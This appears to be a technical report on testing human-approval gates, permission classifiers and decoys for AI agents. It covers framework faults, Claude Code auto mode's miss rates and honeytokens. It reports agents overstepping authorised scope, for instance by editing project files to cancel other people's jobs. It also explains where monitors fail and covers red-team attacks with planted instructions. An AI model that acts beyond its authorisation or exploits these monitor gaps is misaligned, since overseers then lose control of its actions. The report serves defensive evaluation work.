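For each model, the study gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the rate at which rejected actions are still executed. This bound follows from the sample size alone.

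Let p be the true, unknown rate at which a model executes rejected actions, and let p̂ be the observed share in n trials. The usual textbook interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When p̂ is 0, the square root is 0 and the interval shrinks to a point, as if 100 clean runs had proved that the rate is exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this interval for small evaluations and describes the Wilson interval as one of the alternatives. Wilson's method uses the unknown p inside the square root instead of the observed p̂. It keeps every value of p that satisfies

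|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting p̂ = 0 and squaring both sides gives

p² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n.

Dividing by p and multiplying by n gives np ≤ z²(1 − p), and therefore

p ≤ z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/103.84 ≈ 3.7%.

So a model that executed one rejected action in 27 (3.7%) could still have produced no failures in 100 trials, with a probability of 0.963¹⁰⁰, or about 2.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out a different method for medical trials with no adverse events. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, which gives a one-sided limit of 3.0% here. The choice of method matters much less than the number of trials. By Wilson's formula, it takes 381 trials without a failure to bring the bound below 1%, and 3,838 to bring it below 0.1%.

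This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and drawn at random from the situations the tester cares about. Deng and colleagues picked cases they thought likely to cause trouble, and the 100 cases involve only 50 customers, so their trials were neither random nor independent. They call their intervals descriptive and say that their rates don't estimate how common the faults are in real use. The rate in everyday use could be lower, but it could also be higher in a kind of situation they didn't include.

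### Approvals that the software lost

The second layer is the framework, the ready-made software developers use to build an agent. It passes calls to the tools, pauses when a person has to decide, and resumes afterwards. Deng and colleagues tested frameworks separately from models by fixing the proposed calls in advance, so any difference had to come from the framework.

The largest fault was in CrewAI. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes how a process can pause, save its state automatically and resume when a person answers, for example through Slack. In version 1.15.37, none of the 672 rejected actions took effect, but 336 of the 672 approved ones never ran. CrewAI had recorded the approval and kept the business data intact, but it had lost the scheduler's record that a step was still waiting to run. This happened when the process paused where parallel branches join or where it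 chooses its next route. After a repair to this part of the code, all 672 approved actions ran.

The failure of exactly half the approvals suggests a fault that some of the test conditions trigger every time. The 672 runs covered only 37 different actions, repeated under various conditions, so the result doesn't show that half of all approvals fail for CrewAI's users. Despite these failures, CrewAI would have passed every test in a suite of only negative tests.

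Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. In three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations and the person approved both. The software carried out both cancellations when the approvals arrived separately, but when they arrived in one reply, it carried out only one, in every task and with every model.

Failing to carry out an approved action is often safer than carrying out a rejected one, but not when the approved action would remove a danger, such as by cancelling a leaked password. The password would still work, and the person who clicked Approve would have every reason to think it didn't.

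Faults like these can survive because developers rarely test this part of an agent well. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the test suites of ten large open-source agents. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that depend on a model's output. Checks on tool calls were among the better-tested parts. The code that coordinates the agent's steps had larger gaps, and this is the kind of code that failed in CrewAI, which was not one of the ten agents studied.

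### A transfer whose condition no longer held

An agent can also act on an approval when it shouldn't. In a simulated bank, Deng and colleagues had a customer approve a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Suppose, with invented figures, that the account holds $1,000, the reserve is $500 and the transfer is $400. While the agent is paused, another authorised payment of $200 goes through. The transfer would now leave $400, which is less than the reserve, so the approval no longer covers it.

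The agents ran on a framework called Agno, and in all four runs of this kind they made the transfer anyway. The result was the same with all three models, although the researchers had to adapt the set-up for two of them. Agno had stored the approval as permission to make one particular call, and when the agent resumed, it made that call without checking the balance.

In a related test, the balance stayed the same, but the customer withdrew the first transfer and approved a different one in the message that resumed the agent. In all four runs where the customer had originally approved the first transfer, Agno executed it before the agent processed the new message.

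One run with Approve and one with Reject would not reveal either fault, because the transfer happens after Approve and not after Reject, as it should. The tester needs a third run in which the customer approves and something relevant changes before the agent resumes. The agent should then either make no transfer or ask the customer again.

One remedy is to check the approval again immediately before the action. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or under which policy. In their design, a separate component holds the only credential for the action, so the agent can't go around it. Before acting, the component verifies that:

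- the steps that the agent followed included the required approval
- the decision was made under the policy version fixed for this transaction
- the item it is about to act on is identical to the one the person approved
- any reused or automatic approval meets its own conditions.

This would stop an agent from merging code that had changed since the review. It would not, by itself, stop the bank transfer, because the amount and recipient were what the customer had approved and only the balance had changed. Somebody would also have to write the reserve into the policy as a condition that the software checks just before paying. Bindschaedler and colleagues have tried the design on synthetic workflows and 271,035 recorded cases, but not in a live approval system.

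The bank test was possible because the customer stated the condition. Most people who approve a payment also assume, without writing it down, that the account has enough money and that the recipient hasn't just been exposed as a fraud. No test will check such a condition until somebody thinks of it.

### Workflows in which the answer made no difference

The third layer consists of complete workflows published for n8n, a platform where users connect apps and AI models by drawing links between steps. Deng and colleagues selected 100 workflows with an approval step they could interpret. They ran the part after the approval in n8n itself and intercepted outgoing messages so that none reached a real customer. After they removed runs that never finished, workflows that failed the positive control and pairs they couldn't compare, 59 workflows remained.

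Of these, 55 withheld the action after Reject and four carried it out. Three of the four acted without checking which button the person had pressed. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a post on social media. The fourth had a separate branch for rejections, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

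All four had passed a check that an approval step was present. Such checks are attractive because they need only the workflow's diagram and can run on every change. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions. The simple one looks for at least one step involving a person. The stricter one deletes every human step from the diagram and searches for a remaining route from the start to a sensitive tool. If there is none, every route to that tool includes a human step.

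The stricter check catches a dangerous mistake, a side route that avoids the approval, but it can pass a workflow that ignores a rejection. For example, a workflow might draft a message, ask a person to approve it, and then send it. Deleting the approval step cuts the only route to sending, so the workflow passes. It still sends the message after a rejection, because the link from "ask" to "send" doesn't depend on the answer. The check misses this fault because the diagram shows the order of the steps but not how the workflow uses the answer.

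The error in the workflow that wrote "Approved" on its rejection branch is even harder to catch. The workflow would pass even a check that the route divides after the approval step, because it does divide. Somebody has to inspect what the rejection branch writes to find the error.

The rules behind a diagram check can also be wrong. One sample policy in *Agentproof* is meant to require approval for deployments (releases of new software). As written, it requires an approval after the deployment, when the approval should surely come before.

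Surveys that count approval steps don't show whether a person's answer controls the action. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) found a human step between the model and an outside action in only 167 of 6,003 public n8n workflows, or 2.8%. They counted a workflow if any route had such a step, even if other routes avoided it, and they note that a workflow file doesn't show what happens when the workflow runs. A person's answer may therefore control the action in fewer than 167 of the workflows.

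Four of 59 is 6.8% (Wilson interval 2.7% to 16.2%), but because of how the 59 were selected, this can't be taken as a rate for n8n in general. The four cases do show that an approval step can exist and still be useless.

### From paired runs to a CI test

The invented company can replace row 4 of its table with a small set of paired runs. As before, a stand-in for the model makes the calls, and the real agent software handles them. Each run starts from a fresh copy of both projects, and the stand-in proposes edits to files in the colleague's "billing" project:

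| What happens after the system asks | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The colleague approves | The edit appears once |
| The colleague rejects | The file never changes, and permitted work in the agent's own project continues |
| The colleague approves one edit and rejects another | Only the approved edit appears |
| The colleague approves two edits in one reply | Both edits appear |
| The colleague approves, and the agent restarts before resuming | The edit appears once |
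| The colleague approves, then changes the same file | No edit, and the system asks again |
| The colleague sends an empty reply or none at all | The file never changes |

The first two rows are the basic pair. The others cover the situations in which Deng and colleagues found faults, plus the missing answer, which they left out. For the rejected edits, the test should record every write to the file during the run, because the agent could make the edit and undo it, and comparing the file before and after would miss this. For actions that leave the machine, such as sending an email, the test should intercept the outgoing request.

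The last row matters because software has to do something when nobody answers. CrewAI lets developers choose a default outcome for an empty reply, and its documentation recommends a safe one. But one example in that documentation sets the default to "approved", and the next step publishes the content, so a person who pressed Enter without typing would publish it.

CrewAI can also use a language model to turn a free-text answer into a label such as "approved" or "rejected". The software ensures that the label is on the developer's list, but the model could still choose the wrong one. A company that uses this feature should test it with refusals worded as people would write them, such as "hold off until Monday".

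With a stand-in for the model, each pair needs to run only once per change, unless parallel steps can finish in a different order each time. CI should also run the pairs whenever the company upgrades its framework, since a new version can lose approvals that the old one handled correctly.

In the nightly tests with a live model, the run should fail if the agent carries out even one rejected action. Approvals need a threshold, because the models in the study left about 2% of approved actions unfinished. If the company required all 20 of 20 approved actions to be completed, a model with a 98% completion rate would fail on about a third of nights even though nothing had changed. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for agents, reduces the number of repeated runs with sequential analysis, which checks results as they come in and stops once there is enough evidence for a verdict.

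Finally, the company should check that the paired tests can fail. The ten test suites that Xiong and colleagues examined caught an average of only 33.6% of the errors planted in the code that depends on a model's output. A program can plant the faults from the study, making the agent software ignore the answer, write "approved" on the rejection path, or forget a waiting step after a restart. The first two faults should make the Reject run fail, and the third should make the restart run fail. If the restart run still passes, the stand-in probably resumed before the software had shut down, so the test never exercised the restart.

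## One permission classifier and its different miss rates

Paired tests can show that a person's answer controls the action, but that gives little protection if the person approves everything. In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the person's place. Anthropic and several outside groups have since measured auto mode's miss rate (also called the false negative rate), which is how often it lets through something it should block. Their figures range from under 6% to 81%.

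### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too, so these rates don't prove inattention. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read plans more carefully, but they may instead reject plans because they want a different design.

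Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, and some reports had both problems. Reading the prompt more closely wouldn't have helped much in those 31, since a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains.

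*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents, a different task from approving tool calls. Their approval rates rose over time by 9 to 10 percentage points, with similar increases for three different agents. This pattern fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one agent, but all three agents may have improved at once, and the comparison was underpowered, according to the study.

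A user who stops answering prompts may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Which calls reach the classifier

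In the March design, most calls never reached the classifier. Claude Code ran read-only tools without review, along with calls that matched a user's own allow rules, unless those rules were very broad. It also let the agent create and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo such changes with version control. The classifier reviewed the rest, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and calls to launch subagents, which are other agents that handle part of a task.

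The classifier was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with long instructions that included more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or switching off logging, plus a few exceptions and a description of the services the user trusts. The model also had to read the user's authorisation narrowly, so a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) didn't authorise a mass deletion.

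Each review began with a quick filter, in which the model answered yes or no in a single token and leaned towards blocking. If the filter passed the call, the call ran. If the filter flagged it, the model reviewed the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict. This saves money because only flagged calls need the slower second stage. However, the second stage can release a flagged call but cannot catch one that the filter has passed.

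The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removed the agent's explanations and the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations because the classifier might accept a persuasive excuse for something the agent shouldn't do, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It removed the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. (A separate check scans those results and adds a warning before the agent reads them.) The classifier did worse when Anthropic tried including both kinds of text. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

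The classifier has little information about the agent's surroundings. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to planted instructions.

When the classifier blocked a call, the agent received the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stopped the agent and turned to the user. If no user was present, it ended the run. This limit matters because every retry is another chance to get through. If an agent tried three variants of a forbidden action and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real variants are probably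 not independent, so the true figure is likely lower.

Anthropic has since changed this behaviour. According to its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, an unattended run now continues after it reaches the limit, although the blocked action still doesn't run. The agent can therefore keep trying with nobody watching.

### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic measured the quick filter alone and then the whole procedure:

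| | Quick filter alone | With the slow review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees. The slow review cut mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also released roughly one in nine of the overreaching actions the filter had flagged.

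An action overreaches when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or somebody had flagged it later. A rate of 17% corresponds to nine misses. Solving Wilson's inequality from the previous section for p gives the limits

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

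With p̂ = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, this becomes (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, or 9.4% to 29.7%. So the classifier may miss as few as about one in eleven overreaching actions or as many as about three in ten. For the synthetic leaks, the same formula gives 4.4% to 7.3%. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the 17% and 5.7% miss rates.

The filter's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs over the same cases, but that would hardly narrow the range, because there would still be only 52 different actions.

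The range also leaves out errors that aren't due to chance. The set includes only actions that somebody noticed, and overreach that people overlook may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and to choose what the classifier reads, so the true miss rate may be somewhat higher than 17%. Outsiders can't rerun the test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of vendors' self-tests, which cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

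Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might have treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

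A false positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If the classifier reviews 26 harmless calls, it has about a 10% chance of blocking at least one by mistake (1 − 0.996²⁶). Mistaken blocks alone could therefore explain the result at Gusto, a payroll software company that found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic offers that result as evidence that the classifier is effective.

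### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The first outside evaluation came a month after the launch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope was not. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each kind, they varied how explicit the wording was (four levels), how many targets it could match (four levels) and how much was at stake (two levels), which made 128 tasks.

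A mechanical rule determined the authorised targets in advance. A target qualified only if it matched the ticket number, owner and environment in the request. If a user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development queue, the agent could cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, although both have the same ticket number. The correct answers therefore came from the user's request and not from auto mode's own rules.

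Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked through the tasks in isolated containers, where simulated commands logged every change. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared the targets of each action with the authorised list:

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
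| 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The classifier reviewed 91 of those unsafe actions and allowed 64, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, so leniency alone does not explain its errors.

Auto mode allowed the 93 file edits because they were inside the project folder, where the simulated systems kept their job lists and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the job list instead, and the test treated this as cancelling the job. A conformance test would have passed all 93 edits, including the 51 that affected something the user hadn't authorised, because the specification exempts edits inside the project. Enforcement worked correctly, but the specification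 didn't match the intended permissions.

No improvement to the classifier could have stopped those 51. If e is the share of unsafe actions that skip the classifier and m is its miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is

e + (1 − e)m.

In this test e was 51/142, or 36%. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for the classifier, the overall miss rate would have been 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.17, or about 47%. With a perfect classifier it would still have been 36%. The value of e depends heavily on the environment. Ji and colleagues' agent often lacked the proper command and had access to a list it could edit. Where the real list is on a remote server, editing a local copy would do nothing. The exemption matters more for teams whose project files control live systems, such as a configuration file that determines which servers run.

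The 70.3% miss rate has more to do with the classifier's input. To identify job-dev-4812-s as somebody else's, the classifier would need the list of jobs, which the agent obtained as a tool result and Claude Code removed from that input. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier classifies commands by how sweeping they look instead of checking each target. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests that named a single target and 77.6% for the vaguest and broadest requests, although differences between the kinds of work explain part of that gap.

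The labels seem reasonably reliable, though some are open to dispute. A person independently labelled 50 of the 253 actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44. Reversing the other six labels would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But if the two disagreed equally often on the remaining actions, about 30 labels in total would be in dispute, and the effect could be larger. All six disagreements concerned ambiguous cases, such as edits with no clear target, rather than actions on plainly off-limits targets.

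Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. They also ran each task only once, with one model. Their results are better evidence of where auto mode is weak than of how often it fails in normal use. Auto mode helped only slightly on these tasks, with the agent finishing 32.8% of them safely, compared with 29.7% when it had no permission checks.

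### People and the classifier on the same commands

A classifier's miss rate is more informative when compared with the alternative, which for most users is reviewing commands themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

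The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). From the overlaps that Anthropic reports, the full breakdown follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers would have stopped only six of them. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue for permission prompts. Unless Anthropic placed the planted command at random, part of the decline might reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since those who click fastest get through the most.

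There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a developer at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The company that sells the classifier also commissioned the study and chose the commands. It doesn't report how many different commands there were, and if there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are much weaker evidence about the classifier than they seem. The danger was also visible in the text of each command, which favors a classifier that reads text. Every planted command was dangerous, so there were no positive controls.

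Even with generous allowances for all this, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain away. The gap supports the claim that auto mode beats a typical user clicking through prompts. It doesn't contradict what Anthropic wrote in March about careful reviewers, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. For example, each mode could have had 100,000 sessions, 63 of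 them with serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and they may choose differently for risky work.

### Attacks by hired testers

Anthropic also brought in two outside companies to attack auto mode. One was Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agent sessions. Apollo also used adaptive attacks and existing benchmarks for monitoring systems.

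According to Anthropic, Apollo shared one set of successful attacks and held back another. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

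The held-back set is valuable because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to it. The fall from 12% to 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied, but the two held-back rates give a similar result. With those rates, a classifier that started at 12% would end at 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or just under 8%. Apollo is independent of Anthropic, but the rates come from Anthropic's account, and Apollo calls the work a pilot for developing its methods. The attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would be likely to do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

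The other company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, which is less than one in 720. The models almost never followed the planted instructions, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The lack of successful attacks therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the signed-token gate.

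The programmer Simon Willison responded to the August results on his blog. He accepted that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he pointed to the 11% of planted commands that still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any classifier could stop harm hidden in a third-party package that the agent seems to have a good reason to run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

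### Harm that the command doesn't show

Two outside groups have since tested auto mode on new material, and one of them directly studied hidden harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that comes with the project. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task also has a harmless version, with the same request, files and command, in which the tool does only its job.

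A classifier that receives only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, so it has to allow both or block both. Auto mode mostly allowed both. It blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran with no approval step. In one case, a command to update a database also dropped three of its tables. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a script does if the agent wrote it during the session, because the script's text then appears in a tool call. The text of a script that was already in the project doesn't appear there.

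Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in a disposable copy of the workspace with the network switched off. A model then reads a short report of what changed, and the system keeps or discards the changes. With this method, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the twins. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with it, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A malicious program could still behave well until it detects that it has left the copy, and none of the tasks tested for that.

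The 62.7% counts harmful outcomes, so it depends on what the agent tried as well as on what the classifier allowed. Wu and colleagues also ran the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, instead of the Claude model that Anthropic uses by default. A better model might flag unfamiliar tools more often, but it couldn't read a file that wasn't in its input.

### Calls the task never needed

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much an agent could do beyond its task, whether or not it would ever try. They took the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo and generated calls that each task doesn't need. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a rent payment to a new amount. Checking the account balance is unnecessary, and so is redirecting a different payment to a stranger, but the second would do far more damage. Each unneeded call c therefore gets a weight w(c), from 1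 for a reversible look at the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score is

Σ w(c) over the unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ w(c) over all the unneeded calls.

Auto mode scored 30%, with an interval of 26% to 34%. Four research systems, including Progent, scored between 8% and 13%. Without the weights, auto mode's score would be 54%, so it was stricter with harmful calls than with trivial ones. On a common set of 316 legitimate calls, auto mode refused between four and eight, while the research systems refused between 17 and 127. Someone who wants few interruptions might reasonably accept auto mode's higher score.

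Anthropic would not count many of these "misses" as errors, because it designed auto mode to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, not every call that a task doesn't need. It is less debatable that auto mode should block the calls that would carry out AgentDojo's own attacks, and it would have allowed 74 of the 581 attacks it faced. Sharma and colleagues note that AgentDojo's built-in checks confirm only 27% of their labels, while the other 73% rest on rules the researchers wrote.

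When they repeated the test with identical input, two runs agreed on only 95% to 96% of the verdicts, so a forbidden call that auto mode blocks once may go through the next time. The results also depended on where they put the instruction that made the agent attempt a call. When it was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as the user's consent. When they moved the instruction to the system prompt, auto mode began to block calls. A tester who types "now delete the backups" into the chat is therefore testing an authorised action.

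### Why the rates differ

| Measurement | What auto mode had to stop | What decided that it should | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic generated them as leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overreaching actions | An employee rejected or flagged them | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks | A list of targets fixed in advance | 81.0% |
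| Apollo Research, July | Synthetic attacks | The testers built them as attacks | 12%, then 7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones | 11% |
| Sharma and colleagues, September | Calls that the task didn't need | The task's reference solution and goal | 30%, weighted by harm |

The low miss rates come from actions designed to be dangerous, which tend to look dangerous. Ji and colleagues' unsafe actions look just like safe ones unless one knows who owns the target. A classifier could get much better at catching planted commands without getting any better at catching unsafe actions of this kind.

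The oracles can also classify the same action differently. Suppose an agent removes a colleague's job by editing a list in the project folder. Allowing the edit is a miss under Ji and colleagues' rule but correct under Anthropic's specification, which exempts it. The action would appear in Anthropic's collection of real cases only if an employee had noticed it.

Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version of auto mode, with Sonnet 4.6. The default classifier is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has added many block rules. Before running a command that could discard unfinished work, Claude Code now also reports to the classifier whether any such work exists. Some of the April misses might not happen today. File edits are still exempt, except on protected paths, so the 51 unsafe edits would probably still go through unless the lists were on a protected path.

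### What the invented company can measure

None of these figures is the miss rate for the invented company's own agent, but the company can estimate one. It would collect dangerous actions of the kinds it fears, including edits to project files that control live systems, and have somebody label them according to the company's intent before seeing any verdicts. If the true rate is near 17%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 217 actions (1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.05²). The company also needs a set of harmless actions as positive controls, and it should run both sets several times because the verdicts vary.

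The company should rerun the same actions when Anthropic changes the classifier and look at those whose verdict has changed. A single overall miss rate isn't enough, because in Apollo's pilot the stronger classifier missed some attacks that the weaker one had caught. The company should record the version and the classifier's model with every result.

For some actions, even the lowest of these miss rates is too high. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" makes the classifier block deployments, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode. The company can test this rule on every change, as it does with the others in its table.

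## Decoy credentials and tools that no task should touch

Rules and classifiers have to separate good tool calls from bad ones, and auto mode's miss rates show how hard that can be. Decoys avoid much of this difficulty because any use of a fake credential, file or tool is worth investigating.

### Trap files and honeytokens

Tripwire, a Unix program released in November 1992, helped administrators find files that intruders had altered. As Kim and Spafford explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1993), it stored a fingerprint of each file's contents, recomputed it later and reported any difference. The files it watched were real files rather than decoys, but its name came from the idea of "trap files" that an administrator plants for snoopers. Opening a trap file changes its recorded last-access time, which Tripwire can report.

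The word "honeytoken" dates from 2003. Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, quotes a mailing-list message in which Augusto Paes de Barros suggested using accounts and documents as traps, rather than only whole computers. A paper from Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for an invented patient, John F. Kennedy. No doctor treats this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. The paper also suggests planting a different fake login in each manager's email, so that if somebody tries one, it shows whose mail they have been reading. It adds that a person who touches a decoy may just be a confused employee, and that it takes other evidence to find out.

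### From placement to response

The simplest decoy for an agent is a credential. The invented company could put a fake Amazon cloud key where an agent looking for credentials would find it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes a service called Canarytokens, which makes such a key by creating a real user account at Amazon. The service then watches Amazon's activity log for any use of the key, with a delay of some minutes. A newer tool, Snare, raises the alarm on the agent's own machine before the key reaches Amazon. A fake file can work similarly, such as a document that contacts its owner when somebody opens it.

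Developers can plant fake tools where agents look for real ones. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server offers a list of tools and the agent's software connects and picks from it. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a decoy entry that a developer can add to an agent's MCP settings. The entry points to a server whose tools appear to hand out credentials. The developer chooses whether the alarm goes off when an agent connects to the server or only when it calls a tool. Thinkst, the security company that runs Canarytokens, recommends alerting only on tool calls for teams that already use MCP, because this produces less noise.

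*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test, in a small cloud laboratory, of every step from contact with a decoy to the response. A client playing the attacker logged in to a decoy server, which sent an alert. An intermediate program checked where the alert came from, removed the password from it, signed it and passed it to the gateway that guarded the records. The gateway then refused that client's requests, although the client held a valid key. The first refusal came no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, and another client completed all 100 of its requests afterwards.

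Blocking a single client for a limited time (15 minutes in Ghifiardi's design) is sensible because the alarm may be mistaken. A person can use that time to find out what happened, but only with a good record. Thinkst's alert contains the client's network address, the name of the tool and the owner's note about where the decoy is, but not the reason the agent used it. A company called Decoy says in *Anatomy of a tripwire* that it also logs the session, the arguments, the surrounding tool calls and, where possible, the prompt that led to the call. The invented company should keep all of this, along with the versions of the model and the permission rules.

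Every decoy also needs a unique value. Tracebit, another vendor, gives each CI run its own fake credentials, so an alarm identifies the repository, workflow and run.

### How often agents touch decoys

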